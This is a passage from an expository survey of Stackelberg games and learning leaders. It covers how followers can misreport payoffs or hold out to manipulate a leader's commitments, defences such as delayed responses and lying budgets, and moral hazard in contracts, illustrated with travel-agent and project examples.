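The follower needs to know the leader's payoffs to work out his best lie in advance. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed that a follower who doesn't know them can still find his best lie by reporting one set of false payoffs after another and watching how she responds. For example, if he reports that Left is best for him whatever she does, she commits to whichever of her actions is best for her against Left, and he learns something about her payoffs from that choice. They proved that the number of reports he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the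 problem.

Chen, Deng and colleagues assume that the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower and never suspects that she is being tested. This is easiest to imagine on an online platform, where one customer can open many accounts. Their method also assumes that when several commitments are equally good for the leader, the follower can check whether a particular one is among them. If the leader suspects a lie, she may still struggle to respond. They cite an earlier proof that even approximating her best defence is NP-hard.

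*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* reports similar results for games with several moves. If the leader must choose one action at each of her turns, the follower can again bring about any ending that gives her at least her maximin value, and he can find the one he likes best in time proportional to the size of the game. If she can randomise, giving her the maximin value is no longer enough. For example, no lie can make her toss a coin between two branches if one gives her more than the other, because she would put all the probability on the better branch. Even so, the follower's best lie earns him at least as much against a leader who can randomise as against one who can't.

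### Lying to a leader who can pay

None of these models includes payments. Adding payments gives the follower a new reason to lie, but the same limit on lying applies, because payments can't raise the leader's maximin value. If the follower only wants to hurt her, promising him money doesn't increase the payoff she can guarantee herself.

Without discounts, the travel agent's customer would fly Ryan Air whatever he told her about his tastes, so lying would gain him nothing. With discounts, he can claim that he needs almost 95 dollars off to choose Air India. She would agree, since she would keep slightly more than the 5 dollars she would earn from Ryan Air. That 5 is her maximin value, because no flight pays her a lower commission. If he really needs only 30 dollars off, the lie raises his payoff from 200 to almost 265.

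The follower gets all of the joint payoff of 270 except the leader's 5. In any game where the leader commits to a single action and pays the follower, a lying follower can aim for the outcome with the largest joint payoff and keep everything above her maximin value, if she gets at least that value there before paying. He claims that his payoff in every other outcome is the negative of hers, so she can't gain from any of them. For the outcome he wants, he claims a payoff just high enough that she is willing to pay him to choose it.

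Payments do not necessarily make lying more profitable, though. In the two-by-two game above, a leader who believes that Right is worth 0.99 to the follower could always play Up and pay him 0.99 for playing Left. She would again keep 0.01 and he would get 0.99.

Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, describe a follower who lies through his choices alone. Their leader commits to one action per round and learns from her own payoffs:

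| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Down** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays Left, so the leader settles on Up and the follower gets 0.1 per round. If he instead answers Up with Right, he loses only 0.05 each time, and the leader comes to believe that Up gives her 0.1. Down then looks better to her, at 0.2, so she switches to it and he gets 1 per round.

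She couldn't prevent this by paying him. When she plays Up, Left is worth 0.3 to her, and she can get 0.2 by playing Down, so she would offer him at most 0.1 to play Left. That would bring his payoff to 0.2, far below the 1 he gets when she plays Down.

Yu and Chen point out that a follower who sees only his own payoffs can't plan such a deception and does best to respond honestly. If he can also observe the leader's payoffs, even with some noise, he can learn to mislead her while she is learning to lead him.

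### Holding out for a better offer

A customer who books every month has to turn down discounts he would like to have, rather than just report a false number once. Suppose he needs 30 and the agent offers 45. If he accepts, she keeps offering 45, and he gains 15 each month. If he refuses once, she concludes that he needs more and offers 60 from then on, so he gains 30 in every later month.

Let γ be his discount factor, meaning that a dollar next month is worth γ dollars to him now. Accepting is worth 15/(1 − γ) in total, and refusing is worth 30γ/(1 − γ). He therefore holds out if

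γ ≥ 1/2.

Most customers would be patient enough for that. A leader who is trying to learn gives him even more reason to refuse, because she will lower the offer once he accepts 45. If she dropped it to 30 in the next round, he would hold out whenever γ was at least 1/3.

Even with the agent's limit of 95, the customer can gain a lot by waiting. With γ = 0.9, a customer who could have 45 every month would rather refuse for 13 months in a row if this eventually got him 95.

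The following plan shows how patience can make his answers useless to her. Suppose again that some customers need 30 and others need 60. In the first month she offers c. She offers 30 for ever to those who accept and 60 for ever to those who refuse. A customer who needs 30 gains c − 30 by accepting, compared with 30γ/(1 − γ) by refusing, so he accepts only if

c ≥ 30 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.4, an offer of 50 is enough, and it separates the two types. If γ is above 1/2, she would have to offer more than 60, which the other customers would also accept. With γ = 0.9, she would have to offer 300.

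She can avoid the problem by committing to offer 60 every month, whatever her customers do. Refusing then gains them nothing later, so they answer honestly, but her commitment stops her from using what she learns. With equal shares of the two types, she earns 40 on average.

### Acting on his answers later

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, proposed a compromise. The leader still learns from the follower's answers, but waits D rounds before she acts on any of them. She announces this policy in advance. If his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most he can gain from a false answer is then

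γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ).

He won't give up more than this in the current round to mislead her.

In the travel example, a false answer can gain the customer at most 65 dollars a month, the difference between 95 and 30. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 months, these gains are worth at most about 3.35 dollars to him now. A customer who needs 30 will therefore accept an offer of 45, which gains him 15 dollars immediately. If a customer refuses 45, the agent can conclude that he needs at least 41.65.

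The follower's answers are now almost honest, but he may still choose any response whose payoff is within a small amount ε of his best one. A leader who can pay can rule out the responses that are only near-best by adding ε to her payment. Haghtalab and colleagues study leaders who can't pay, and designed learning methods that still work when some answers are slightly wrong.

The simplest way to organise the delay is to run D separate copies of a learning method, so that the answer in round 1 affects the offer in round D + 1, the answer in round 2 affects round D + 2, and so on. This can multiply the leader's regret by D. In several kinds of game, she can do better by collecting answers in batches and revising her plan only between batches. For a seller who is learning what price to charge, the regret then grows roughly as

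√T + 1/(1 − γ)

over T rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors. The follower's patience adds to her regret instead of multiplying it. For guards who protect n targets from an attacker, the corresponding figure is n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)).

These guarantees require a leader who is much more patient than the follower. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that she doesn't discount the future and, in their main results, that she knows γ. If she doesn't know γ, then in two of their games, the ones with guards and with prices, she can run several versions of the method with longer and longer delays, but her regret is then multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) after all.

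The delay is impractical for the travel agent. Fifty monthly rounds take more than four years, and the games in which Srisawad and colleagues tested their offers lasted only 40 rounds. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, she would have to wait about 750 months for the same protection. With a seller who changes prices every minute, 750 rounds take less than a day.

### A follower with a limited budget for lying

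Güçlü and colleagues ask how much the leader loses if the follower can do only a limited amount of lying, rather than how she can discourage lies. In their game, the leader has to estimate only one number, the follower's type, and he wants her to get it wrong. In one of their examples, he does best if she believes his type is three times its true value.

To mislead her, he has to move his action away from his best response, and the payoff he gives up is proportional to the square of the distance. Güçlü and colleagues write C_T for the total payoff he can sacrifice in this way over T rounds. They proved that the leader's regret then grows in proportion to

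max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

When C_T is zero, this is the log T regret she can achieve against a myopic follower. If he can give up a fixed amount in every round, her regret grows as fast as T, and her average loss never disappears. If his budget grows like √T, so does her regret. The size of his budget matters little until it exceeds log T, because up to that point the noise in her observations adds as much to her regret as his manipulation does.

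A simple policy that averages the leader's past observations achieves the best possible growth rate, and she doesn't need to know the follower's budget to use it. A more sophisticated way of learning wouldn't help her. If she could tell two similar types apart very accurately, a follower of one type could imitate the other by shifting all his actions by a constant amount, and she would learn the wrong type. He gains from this if the wrong type is closer to what he wants her to believe, and he gains more the better she is at telling honest followers apart.

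Güçlü and colleagues also found a case in which the follower's lying helps the leader. She estimates his type with a crude rule that uses only the last observation, and her estimate averages 46 per cent of the true value. He wants her estimate to be higher, so small lies bring it closer to the truth. Her average loss falls from about 0.1461 to 0.1457 when his budget for lying is 0.0003 per round, but rises to 0.1546 when the budget is 0.01.

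The benefit is tiny and depends on the leader using a bad rule. She knows how much the rule understates the follower's type, so she could correct the estimate herself. The averaging policy makes this correction, and its average loss against an honest follower tends to zero.

### Paying for what she cannot see

So far, the leader could always see what the follower did, even if she couldn't tell why he did it. In contract theory, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld note, the principal usually sees only a result that the agent's action makes more or less likely, so she can't promise to pay for the action itself.

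The project in Guruganesh and colleagues' example shows what the leader loses. Success is worth 1 to her. Full effort costs the follower 1/2 and always succeeds, while some effort costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time. If she could see his effort, she would pay him 1/2 for full effort and keep the other 1/2.

If she sees only whether the project succeeds, a promise of 1/2 for success is too low. Full effort would just cover his cost, but some effort would earn him 1/4 on average at a cost of 1/6, a gain of 1/12. Choosing full effort over some effort raises his chance of being paid by 1/2 and his cost by 1/3, so she must promise 2/3 to get full effort. She then keeps only 1/3, and he gains 1/6.

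The follower in this example gains 1/6 even though he has no private preferences. The leader knows his costs exactly, and she could take this gain away if she could fine him, but payoff manipulation doesn't allow fines. With a payment of 1/2 for success and a fine of 1/6 for failure, some effort and full effort would both give him a payoff of 0, and under the strong convention he would choose full effort.

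The leader can also end up paying for success that is due to luck. In the original example, a promise of 1/3 for success is enough to get some effort from the follower. Suppose instead that the project succeeded a quarter of the time even if he did nothing. With the same promise, he would do nothing and collect 1/12 on average, because the expected reward from making some effort would only just cover its cost. She would have to promise 2/3 to get any effort from him.
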